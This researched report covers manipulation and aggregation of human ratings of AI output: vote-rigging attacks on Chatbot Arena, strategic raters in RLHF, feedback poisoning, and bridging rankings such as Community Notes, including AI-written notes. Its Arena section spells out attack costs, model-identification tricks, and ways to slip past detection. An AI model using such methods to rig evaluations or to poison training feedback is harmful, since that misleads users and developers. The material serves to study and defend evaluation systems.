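With three or more outputs, raters can get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings. In the earlier example, 60 raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins the Borda count with 140 points to X's 120. If 21 of the 60 falsely rank Y last, below Z, Y's count drops to 119 and X wins. The same lie works on a standard reward model, which also ranks by Borda count.

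The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any strategyproof voting rule (one where no voter can gain by lying) that always picks one winner must either follow a single fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A better scoring formula therefore can't remove the incentive to lie, though it can change how many people have to lie to affect the result and how much they need to know about everyone else's votes.

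Coordinated raters can change the result of a plain vote if there are enough of them. In the running example, Output A has 100 approvals and Output B has 90. Eleven new accounts that approve only B would put it ahead of A, and 46 would put it ahead of C as well. The smaller camp could also put B ahead of A without any new accounts. Twenty of its members honestly reject both A and B, and if eleven of them approved B just to stop A, B would have 101 approvals.

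### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

Two studies from early 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to change the rankings on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website that ranks AI models by user votes. A visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer, the visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to compute scores.

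People have reasons to manipulate the ranking. It influences companies' funding and product launches, according to TechCrunch (2026), and people also bet on it. Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025* lists about $6 million in trades on whose model would lead the ranking at the end of 2025.

A model's answers can reveal its identity even when its name is hidden to stop people from voting for a favorite. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple classifier could recognize most models by their answers with more than 95 percent accuracy. They then used historical votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the chosen model comes up, which happens in about one round in 65.

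| Move to first place from | False votes needed | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Fourth | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Fifth | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The model in second place had about 20,000 votes, so the 696 false votes amounted to 3.5 percent of its total. Most one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 false votes. The main exception was the third-placed model, which had more than 77,000 votes and took 3,125 false ones to drop one place. Models near the bottom had far fewer votes, and 381 false ones were enough to lift one from 129th place to 125th.

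Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can promote a model more efficiently by also voting in rounds where it doesn't appear. This works because all the scores are calculated together, so a vote between any two models slightly shifts the standing of every other model. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about four places when cast only in rounds where it appeared, and by about ten when cast in every round. Adding 100,000 genuine votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

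Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. They count every round as a vote, so their totals are comparable to those in the right-hand column of the table. Their target models also started around 92nd place, where climbing several places is easier than at the top.

Both teams warned the site in 2024. They ran their simulated votes offline, so no real ranking changed. The site said in a note included in the study by Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since successful false votes would look like honest ones.

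### Defenses and the honest votes they discard

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (rounds played × price per round) + cost of recognizing the model

Without defenses, the first two parts of the cost are close to zero and the whole attack costs about $440. The site has always had some defenses, so this was never the actual price. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and limiting votes per account means the attacker needs more accounts. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, add a cost to every round.

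Ignoring repeated prompts would add about $2.20 to an attacker's cost per round, or about $99,000 over the 45,000 rounds needed to lift the second-placed model. This defense may fail against a company that promotes its own model, because it can recognize that model's answers much more easily than an outsider can.

When the study came out, the site already had bot protection, vote limits and a system for detecting suspicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. But people may vote differently, or stop voting, if logging in means they are no longer anonymous.

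Other defenses analyze the votes themselves. Huang and colleagues designed a statistical test that flags users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. An attacker can pass it by voting in line with the public ranking in every round that doesn't matter to the attack. The site could catch such copying by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but this would make the ranking less accurate for everyone.

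Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that keep casting the same vote removed 80 percent of the simplest attack's gain. Attackers who made some of their votes look ordinary cut the statistical test's detection rate to 20 percent and gave up less than 15 percent of their gain. When the team discarded every vote against a result that past votes had made more than 70 percent likely, the best attacks still gained six or seven places.

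These checks rely on honest users mostly agreeing, so they can flag an informed minority's votes as fraud. In the running example, 90 percent of raters approve of Output C, the medical answer with the wrong dose. A filter that discards any vote against a majority of more than 70 percent would delete the 15 specialists' rejections and raise C's approval to 100 percent. It would keep all the votes on Output A, where raters disagree about taste, because the majority there is only 67 percent.

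### Arena in 2026

Arena had collected 82 million votes by June 2026, nearly 50 times as many as in the simulations, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*. Established models now have more genuine votes, so it takes more false votes to move them in the rankings. A company most wants a high rank when its model is new, and new models are still vulnerable because Arena can list one after as few as 1,000 votes, once its score has stabilized.

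Arena's published rules address some of the risks. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, but users may vote as often as they like. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the ranking code is open and that Arena releases a fraction of its data so that outsiders can audit the results. Voting data can also help attackers. In one simulation by Min and colleagues, attackers who had the full voting record gained about five places on average, compared with three for those who had only the public scores.

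Neither of Arena's documents lists measures against bots or duplicate accounts. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* raised concerns about Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many people, and announced plans for statistical checks and optional logins. A live site is vulnerable to false votes even though it has no answer key to leak, and Arena's founders maintain only that nobody can game it the way people game a fixed test.

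A company can also raise its model's score using only honest votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. With that many attempts, the top score is partly luck. Arena still allows companies to test several versions, but it now marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should remove much of the luck.

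### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

The same problem arises in training, but it is more complicated because raters influence a model that will go on to write many different responses. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that use each rater's choices to estimate how much that rater values each feature of a response, and then combine the estimates. A rater can manipulate such a method by choosing as if they had different values.

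In a small example from the paper, one rater values only one feature, say clarity, and another values only warmth. Response P scores 0.5 on both features, while response Q scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on warmth. The method adds up the raters' satisfaction and picks the response with the highest total.

| | Total for P | Total for Q | Winner | First rater's true satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
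| Both raters are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 | P | 0.5 |
| First rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 | Q | 0.75 |

The first rater gets the response they prefer by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like clarity, which makes P look worthless to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that nearly the same lie defeats a method that picks the response that leaves the least satisfied rater best off. This method protects minorities when raters are honest, but it gives raters a reason to pretend they are less satisfied than they are.

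A single rater can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose all the other raters mildly value accuracy, and output P is accurate. Output Q is inaccurate and full of emojis, which nobody cares about, but it has a trace of something this rater likes. If this rater pretends to care intensely about emojis, Q wins and the group loses almost all the value it could have had. This works because the others' preferences are so weak that, added together, they are no stronger than the strongest preference one rater can report.

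Making a method fully strategyproof can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best choice would bring. With 150 raters, that is less than 1 percent. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the method always follows one rater, that rater may slightly prefer P to Q while everyone else loves Q and gets nothing from P. If the method always chooses between the same two responses, both may be useless.

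They propose a method that avoids this result by also assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its responses separately. The method estimates every rater's values and takes the median for each feature, using the least favorable plausible estimates to allow for uncertainty. Raters can still gain a little by lying because the estimates contain errors, but the limit on that gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The method provably approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

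That last step, however, requires the median of the raters' values to be close to their average. When a few people care a great deal and most don't care at all, the median is zero no matter how strongly the few feel. The students who need to know about the Pell Grant would lose out under this method, and so would the specialists if no one else's choices showed any concern for the dose.

### Paid and screened annotators

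The worst case rarely applies to paid annotators. The proofs assume that raters want a particular result from the trained model, but an annotator's pay doesn't normally depend on how the model behaves. The developer also knows who the annotators are, decides which pairs they judge and can mix in questions with known answers.

One rater also has little power when a developer pools everyone's choices. In the earlier example where raters split 100 to 50, one rater switching to the smaller side would shrink the gap between the fitted scores only from 0.69 to 0.66. The emoji example requires a method that estimates each rater's values separately, so that one person can appear to care more than all the others combined. The theorems may matter more if developers adopt such methods, which some researchers favor as a way to serve people with different values.

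The theorems are most relevant where annotators care about the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of annotators who misreport to promote narratives they favor. Screening may not catch these annotators if they are accurate on everything else. Many annotators who share a political view could also tilt the results without coordinating.

Huang and colleagues point out that relying on known annotators gives a developer more control over raters' qualifications and incentives, but that the results may not carry over to ordinary use. They cite a study in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated generated text very differently from how school teachers did.

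### Poisoned user feedback

Poisoned feedback is feedback that someone submits to change what a model learns. It can change the answers every user gets, whereas a false vote on a leaderboard misleads the people who look at the ranking. Products that train on their users' clicks are more exposed to poisoned feedback than those that use paid annotators, because anyone with an account can take part and honest clicks are scarce. At Meta's rate of about one heart per 1,000 messages, 10,000 messages on a narrow topic would bring about ten hearts, so ten coordinated hearts would make up half of the total on that topic.

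Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work on strategic raters from research on corrupted feedback. Researchers studying corrupted feedback assume that an attacker controls a certain share of the comparisons, and they look for training methods that still work. In some studies the attacker can only reverse choices, and in another can also alter the responses.

This kind of protection also limits the influence of an honest minority. Suppose a developer wants a score that hardly changes no matter what any 10 percent of the raters report. The 15 specialists are 10 percent of the raters in the running example, so Output C must get nearly the same score whether they approve of it or reject it. A rule that treats all raters alike can't guard against 15 liars without also taking away the influence of 15 experts. To tell the two groups apart, the developer needs other information about the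 raters, such as whom they usually agree with or how often they have been right before.

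## Bridging-based ranking: counting agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking gives more weight to approval shared by raters who usually disagree with each other, whereas a plain vote counts every approval equally. With bridging, 50 approvals from each of two opposing camps count for more than 100 from a single camp. To use it, a developer needs each rater's past ratings, which show who usually agrees with whom.

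*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging more broadly, as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. The paper calls the voting pattern "diverse approval" and warns against confusing it with majority approval. The approvers have to respond favorably to the same item, but they don't have to agree on the substance.

The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to possibly misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Only notes with support across viewpoints appear publicly under the post. The company started the program as Birdwatch in January 2021. At first a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful", and researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. The company then switched to bridging, which its own researchers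 describe in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). Meta has since adopted the same kind of algorithm, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

### How bridging differs from similar rules

A supermajority rule raises the share of approvals that an item needs but still ignores who gives them. In the running example, only Output C passes an 84 percent threshold. If the large camp had 1,000 members instead of 100 and the small camp still had 50, Output A would also pass, with 95 percent approval, although everyone in the small camp rejects it.

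Averaging the camps' approval rates gives each camp equal weight, so Output A stays at 0.50 however large either camp is. But strong support in one camp can still make up for weak support in the other. An output approved by 100 percent of one camp and 40 percent of the other would score 0.70, ahead of Output B at 0.60.

A stricter rule scores each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. Output A scores 0 and Output B scores 0.60. The output with 100 and 40 percent approval scores 0.40 and falls behind B, because extra approval in the group that likes it more makes no difference. Remesh, an online deliberation platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, uses this rule with groups that organizers typically specify in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

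Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, break bridging down into approval and pluralism. An item bridges more if more people approve of it, and if its approvers disagree more with one another about other items. A plain average measures only approval, while different bridging rules combine the two in different proportions and so can rank the same items differently.

### The Community Notes model

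Community Notes doesn't require anyone to list the groups. It uses matrix factorization, a technique from recommender systems that can predict how a person would rate a film from that person's other ratings and everyone else's. Community Notes uses it to estimate how much of a note's support is unrelated to the raters' viewpoints.

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that rater u gives note n:

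predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how favorably people rate notes in general.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for people who rate generously.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of a note's support that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. This is the bridging score.
- f_u is the rater factor, which places the rater on the main line of disagreement, and f_n is the note factor, which places the note on the same line.

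The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The model learns these factors only from who rated what, with no information about anyone's politics. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the signs are arbitrary, so a positive factor doesn't stand for any particular political side.

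To find the numbers, the program minimizes this sum over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the prediction error. The other two are penalties, known as regularization, which keep the estimates close to zero unless the ratings clearly support larger ones. Without the penalties, the estimates would be unstable, because a typical rater scores fewer than 1 percent of all notes. Wojcik and colleagues penalized intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so that the fit explains as much as possible through viewpoint before it raises a note's intercept.

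This difference limits the power of a large camp. Suppose only raters with a factor of +1 have rated a note, and they like it much more than the global mean and their own generosity would predict. Raising the note's intercept or its factor would increase the predictions for these raters equally, so the fit uses the combination with the lowest penalty, which assigns five sixths of the increase to the factor and one sixth to the intercept. More ratings from the same camp don't change this split. But if raters at −1 like the note just as much, a high factor would wrongly predict that they dislike it, so the intercept has to rise instead.

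Selvam and colleagues describe this as the factor term absorbing a coalition's support, but it absorbs only part of it. In their data, most rater factors lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For raters at 0.5, the factor term would absorb 56 percent of the increase, leaving 44 percent for the bridging score.

X labels a note "helpful" and displays it when its intercept reaches about 0.40. In the 2022 version, an intercept of −0.08 or lower made a note "not helpful", and anything in between left it at "needs more ratings". That version also required at least five ratings per note and ran the calculation twice. The second run excluded raters who had too often disagreed with the first result, which is a form of reputation weighting. X has since added safeguards against coordinated rating.

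### The running example with two camps

Suppose the model has placed the large camp at +1 and the small camp at −1, all raters are equally generous, and there are no penalties. For each output, the model fits a straight line to the ratings, with the rater factor on the horizontal axis. Because the raters sit at only two positions, the line passes through each camp's average rating. The bridging score is the line's height at zero, halfway between the camps.

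| Output | Average at +1 (large camp) | Average at −1 (small camp) | Output's factor | Bridging score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These scores include the global mean to keep them on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.40 threshold applies to the note intercept alone, so it can't be used for them.

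Bridging reverses the order of A and B. Goyal and colleagues describe the bridging score, with the other numbers fixed, as roughly the average of all the ratings after the model subtracts the effect of viewpoint, with every rater weighted equally. For Output A, viewpoint raises each rating from the large camp by 0.5 and lowers each rating from the small camp by 0.5. Removing this effect turns an approval from the large camp into 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a rejection from the small camp into 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so all 150 adjusted ratings are 0.5.

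A's plain average rises from 0.67 to 0.95 if the large camp grows to 1,000 members who all approve of it. The 900 new ratings also count as 0.5 each, so A's bridging score stays at 0.50. A camp can't raise its favorite's rank just by having more members.

The score depends on where zero lies. If the large camp were at +0.5 and the small one at −1.5, the same votes would give Output A a score of 0.75. The penalty on rater factors favors a zero point close to where most raters are, so in a real fit a much larger camp may regain some of its advantage. The penalty on note intercepts can counteract this.

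In this example the bridging score equals the average of the two camps' approval rates. The score and the average differ when raters are spread along the line, because the model gives each rater a position instead of assigning them to a group, and a moderate rater doesn't have to belong to either camp. New raters start near zero, so the model treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint.

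### Polis and the product of approval rates

Polis, an online deliberation platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, groups participants by how they vote. Participants write comments on a question and vote on one another's comments. Software then places people who vote alike near each other on a map and treats each cluster as a group.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis scores a comment. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member agrees as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), and it then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted and keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme value. If the two camps in the running example are the groups, the scores are:

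- Output A: 101/102 × 1/52 = 0.02
- Output B: 61/102 × 31/52 = 0.36
- Output C: 91/102 × 46/52 = 0.79

The order is the same as in the Community Notes model, but Output A now scores close to zero instead of slightly behind B. Because the measure uses multiplication, even a small group united in opposition can prevent a comment from scoring high when every other group is unanimously in favor. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, and describes the measure as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority."

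That power depends on whether the software puts the opponents in their own cluster. If it put all 150 raters in one cluster, Output A would score 0.66 and Output B 0.60, and the opponents would lose their protection.

Polis also differs from the worst-off-group rule in a less obvious way. Blair and colleagues consider 100 people split into groups of 70 and 30, and a comment that 60 of the 100 approve.

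| Who approves | Plain average | Average of group rates | Lowest group rate | Product of group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The lowest-rate rule favors the first comment, which has the same approval rate in each group. The product favors the second, which has the same number of approvers in each group, even though most of the larger group rejects it. Blair and colleagues defend the product's ranking as one meaning of bridging, because the second comment creates the most pairs of approvers from opposite groups (900, against 756 for the first). A developer who adopts "bridging" without choosing between these meanings may therefore get a rule that ranks a small group's favorite above a comment that both groups approve at the same rate.

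### The argument for bridging

Bridging-based ranking orders items by agreement between people on opposite sides of a dispute. The argument for it is that these people tend to make different errors, so when they approve of the same item, its quality is a more likely explanation than a shared bias.

The first premise is Condorcet's independence condition applied to camps instead of individuals. Suppose each of two camps approves 30 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, they will both approve the same bad answer only 9 percent of the time, so requiring agreement filters out most of the errors. If they approve the same bad answers, that figure stays at 30 percent and requiring agreement filters out none of the errors.

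Experiments by Wojcik and colleagues suggest that bridging helps overcome the political bias that often pulls people in different directions. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing misleading posts with notes to some and without notes to others. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old supermajority rule reduced that likelihood by 22 percent. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those chosen by other methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

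A second survey, in April 2022, found a smaller reduction of about 26 percent. Both surveys measured whether notes persuade people and seem helpful, not whether they are true. Expert judgments provide more direct evidence on accuracy. According to the review of research in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and professional fact-checkers agreed with notes far more often than they disagreed. Most other subjects have no answer key. Goyal and colleagues observe that anyone who tried to label political notes as true or false would draw criticism from one camp or both.

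#### An error that both camps miss

Output C, the medical answer with the wrong dose, violates the first premise. The two camps disagree about many things, but their knowledge of drug doses doesn't differ. Ninety percent of each camp misses the error, so C's factor is zero and the model attributes all of C's support to quality. Bridging ranks C first with 0.90, as a plain average does, and Polis also ranks it first.

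The specialists can't change this result because they come from both camps in proportion. The model therefore has no camp effect to subtract from their ratings, and it averages their 15 rejections with 135 approvals. Bridging can correct for errors only when they align with the disagreement that the model has learned.

Ovadya and Thorburn also warn that some people on the political left and right may share a prejudice against the same disadvantaged minority, so a statement expressing it would bridge the two sides. They conclude that bridging may be "too neutral" a goal, at least on its own, where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding.

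Bridging does help when the better-informed people form a camp. Suppose everyone in the small camp recognized an error in Output A and everyone in the large camp missed it. The votes would be the same as before, so A would again drop from 0.67 to 0.50 and fall below B. The minority's knowledge would lower A's score, although the model couldn't distinguish that knowledge from the minority's taste.

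#### A true claim that one camp rejects

Suppose instead that Output A is a correct answer about an election result, and the small camp rejects it because its members don't want to believe it. Output A's bridging score is still 0.50, because a rule that ranks items by agreement treats an unwelcome truth the same way as a false statement. Disagreement between opponents therefore isn't good evidence of poor quality, even if their agreement is good evidence of quality.

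*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, which found that X never showed 74 percent of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. It also cites research showing that accurate notes are less likely to get helpful status on more polarizing subjects. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes the same pattern, and *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, warns that bridging may neglect contentious but checkable claims.

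X did show the other 26 percent of the accurate election notes, about three times the share for all notes. Accuracy therefore probably helps a note even on a divisive subject, though the two samples aren't directly comparable. The 74 percent figure still undermines the third premise. A fact-checking program can respond to disagreement by showing nothing, but a developer that ranks AI answers has to put some answer first, and a bridging rule may prefer one that avoids the disputed fact.

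The rule can also favor trivial content. Ovadya and Thorburn note that cat videos win approval from all sides without improving political debate. They suggest combining bridging with other signals, but leave open how to decide which subjects suit bridging.

#### More than one line of disagreement

The Community Notes model has a single factor, so it can correct for only one division among raters. Suppose that factor captures politics, 80 percent of each political camp is under 40, and everyone under 40 approves of an output while everyone else rejects it. Both camps then approve at a rate of 80 percent, so the bridging score is 0.80 even though the raters are completely divided by age. A second factor that placed the age groups at +1 and −1 would lower the score to 0.50.

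Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor in 2022, but it lowered the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one factor because the data were sparse and one factor made the results easier to interpret, but they expected to add more as the program grew. The production system still used one factor when Selvam and colleagues described it in 2026.

Goyal and colleagues defend using a single dimension. In the US Congress, one dimension explains more than 83 percent of the variation in roll-call votes, and the second has been negligible since the early 2000s. Each extra dimension also has to be estimated from the same few ratings per person and may pick up noise. However, *Two Fault Lines* (2026) shows that a second rater dimension learned from some topics predicts ratings on topics left out of the fit, which pure noise wouldn't do. Congress is also a weaker comparison for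 AI outputs, because raters may divide over length or tone as well as politics.

A second dimension could help with Output C. If specialists and other raters disagreed often enough for the model to place them at opposite ends of that dimension, C's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, and Output B would come first with 0.60. But C's score would fall because the two groups disagreed, not because the specialists were right. The model would lower the score of a correct answer in the same way if 15 people with a shared misconception rejected it.

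Blair and colleagues propose a measure, pairwise disagreement, that doesn't depend on any single division. For each pair of people who approve an item, they calculate the share of all items on which the two voted differently. The item's score is the sum of these shares. A comment scores highly if many people approve of it and they disagree about many other things, whatever those things are. In tests on French election data and Polis comments, its rankings were much more stable than Polis's own when some votes were missing. The measure still can't detect an error that nearly everyone misses, and Output C would again come first.

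### Coverage, delay and accuracy of Community Notes

Requiring agreement between opponents leaves most notes without a verdict. Selvam and colleagues counted the notes in X's public data up to January 2025:

| Status | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 145,000 | 7.9% |
| Needs more ratings | 1.63 million | 88.1% |
| Not helpful | 73,300 | 4.0% |
| Total | 1.85 million | 100% |

Nearly 60 percent of the individual ratings were "helpful", but X displayed a much smaller share of the notes. This was partly deliberate, because Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones. They wrote that displaying a poor note would harm the community and the company's reputation.

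The 88.1 percent doesn't measure disagreement, however, because it includes notes that too few people have rated and notes that argue a post is fine as it stands. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that X lets contributors write the second kind but has made them ineligible for helpful status since March 2022. Mohammadi and colleagues found about 105,000 English notes that commented on other notes, often to argue that a note was unnecessary or biased.

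Looking at posts instead of notes avoids some of this problem. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever got a helpful one. Even the post with the most notes, Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his own mugshot, had no helpful note among its 90 by the time of the study. This may be because raters disagreed politically, or because the competing notes split the available ratings.

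A note can also lose its helpful status as new ratings change its score. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear than others, while notes on science and the economy were less likely.

The notes that do appear usually arrive late. Mohammadi and colleagues measured an average delay of 26 hours. They also cite a study that found an average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80 percent of its audience. That study found that a displayed note cuts reposts by nearly half, so the delay removes much of the program's potential effect.

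Bridging causes only part of the delay. *Better with Experience* (2026) timed the two stages separately for health notes. The median time from a post to its first note, which no aggregation rule could shorten, was 6.1 to 7.1 hours, depending on the type of media in the post. The median time from a note to a verdict was another 6.4 to 7.3 hours. Only 10.1 percent of the health notes were eventually rated helpful, little better than the share for all subjects. Many accurate health notes may therefore remain unpublished, and the 98 percent accuracy figure for vaccine notes doesn't measure how many.

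The number of ratings has also not kept up with the number of notes. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but the number of ratings per note fell by 35 percent, so the total number of ratings hardly changed. X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, which can increase the number of notes, but each note still needs ratings from humans on different sides before it can appear.

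## Bridging applied to text written by AI

On X, the bridging score now determines which AI-written notes the public sees. This is the largest known use of bridging to judge AI outputs. Developers can connect AI systems to Community Notes through a public interface, the AI Note Writer API. These systems propose notes alongside human volunteers, and the same scoring rule applies to both. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025.

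### The entry test and the quota

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the system. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are describing and evaluating a system they run.

A new AI writer first submits practice notes that raters don't see. An automated test then checks its 50 most recent notes for three things:

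- At least 95 percent must have working links.
- At least 98 percent must pass a classifier that detects harassment and abuse.
- At least 30 percent must score above the level of the weakest fifth of helpful notes on a model called ClaimOpinion, and no more than 30 percent may fall to the level of the weakest twentieth.

ClaimOpinion uses past ratings to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion. A note can pass all three checks and still be false, since a working link may not support what the note says. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, only five failed on quality. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never published anything, and 32 went on to publish.

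After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its results:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all recent notes

An AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated not helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit the maximum of 500. If eight of a writer's last ten verdicts were "not helpful", it can submit only two notes a day. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4 percent are rated helpful and 9.0 percent not helpful, for a hit rate of 1.4 percent. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

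A note that gets plenty of ratings but no verdict also lowers the hit rate. This often happens to correct notes that one camp rejects, so the quota gives operators a reason to avoid disputed facts.

### How ratings shape an AI writer

The Community Notes team also runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. It uses only the public interface, and its code is open. Past ratings influence it at almost every stage.

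One model first predicts whether a post is likely to get a helpful note from anyone, and the writer drops most posts that are unlikely to get one. Two versions of the language model Grok then research the remaining posts, and each version drafts up to three notes. One version, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and other models screen these drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, another compares it with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, and a third checks whether screenshots of the sources support what the note says about a picture or video.

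Once raters can see the note, the writer checks for new ratings every minute. After three ratings, a statistical model starts to estimate the note's chances of success from the responses of raters on each side and in the middle. The writer deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, though deletion requires more confidence after three or four ratings than after five.

Most of the selection therefore happens before any person sees a note. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed of candidate posts contained about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer considered 117,000 of them, drafted notes for 77,000, submitted notes on 9,000 and had a note rated helpful on 946. Models trained largely on earlier ratings filtered out nearly nine tenths of the drafts before human raters made the final decision.

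Early deletion saves raters' time, but it can remove a correct note before anyone with the relevant knowledge has rated it. The first three raters will usually all lack that knowledge, as with the panels of three that were shown Output C.

### Results by mid-2026

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes X displayed, though its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had only AI-written notes and 30 percent had only human ones. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI notes and saw no need to propose alternatives. But some of the posts with only AI notes might never have attracted a human writer, and on others a person might have written a note if the AI had not been faster.

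The notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can check some of this. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes. It took 304 ratings to produce each displayed AI note and 908 for each displayed human note. These figures somewhat overstate the AI writers' advantage, because 17.6 percent of the human notes defended a post and so were ineligible for display. Without those notes, the human rate is about 10.8 percent. AI writers also have the advantage of working from lists of posts that users have already questioned. Human output stayed at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, so AI notes had not visibly displaced human ones by the end of the period.

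In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes on X, according to the online publication Indicator. It warns that the topics and languages these contributors cover reflect how their operators set them up. X's Keith Coleman replied that people clearly value the notes. Bridging lets raters from different camps influence which notes appear, but only from among those proposed.

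Raters catch some errors in AI-written notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes AI notes that were wrong about whether Donald Trump was president, and raters rejected all of them. In another case, an AI writer proposed a note that falsely claimed an MSNBC video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but a screenshot of the draft spread and led Senator Ted Cruz to post the claim.

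### A field study of 1,614 AI notes

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker built an AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Both had earlier written a paper with X staff, but they work independently of the company and published their code.

Their writer used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The instructions called for sources from across the political spectrum. The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, these notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

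| Raters | Average share of "helpful" ratings, AI notes | Average share of "helpful" ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

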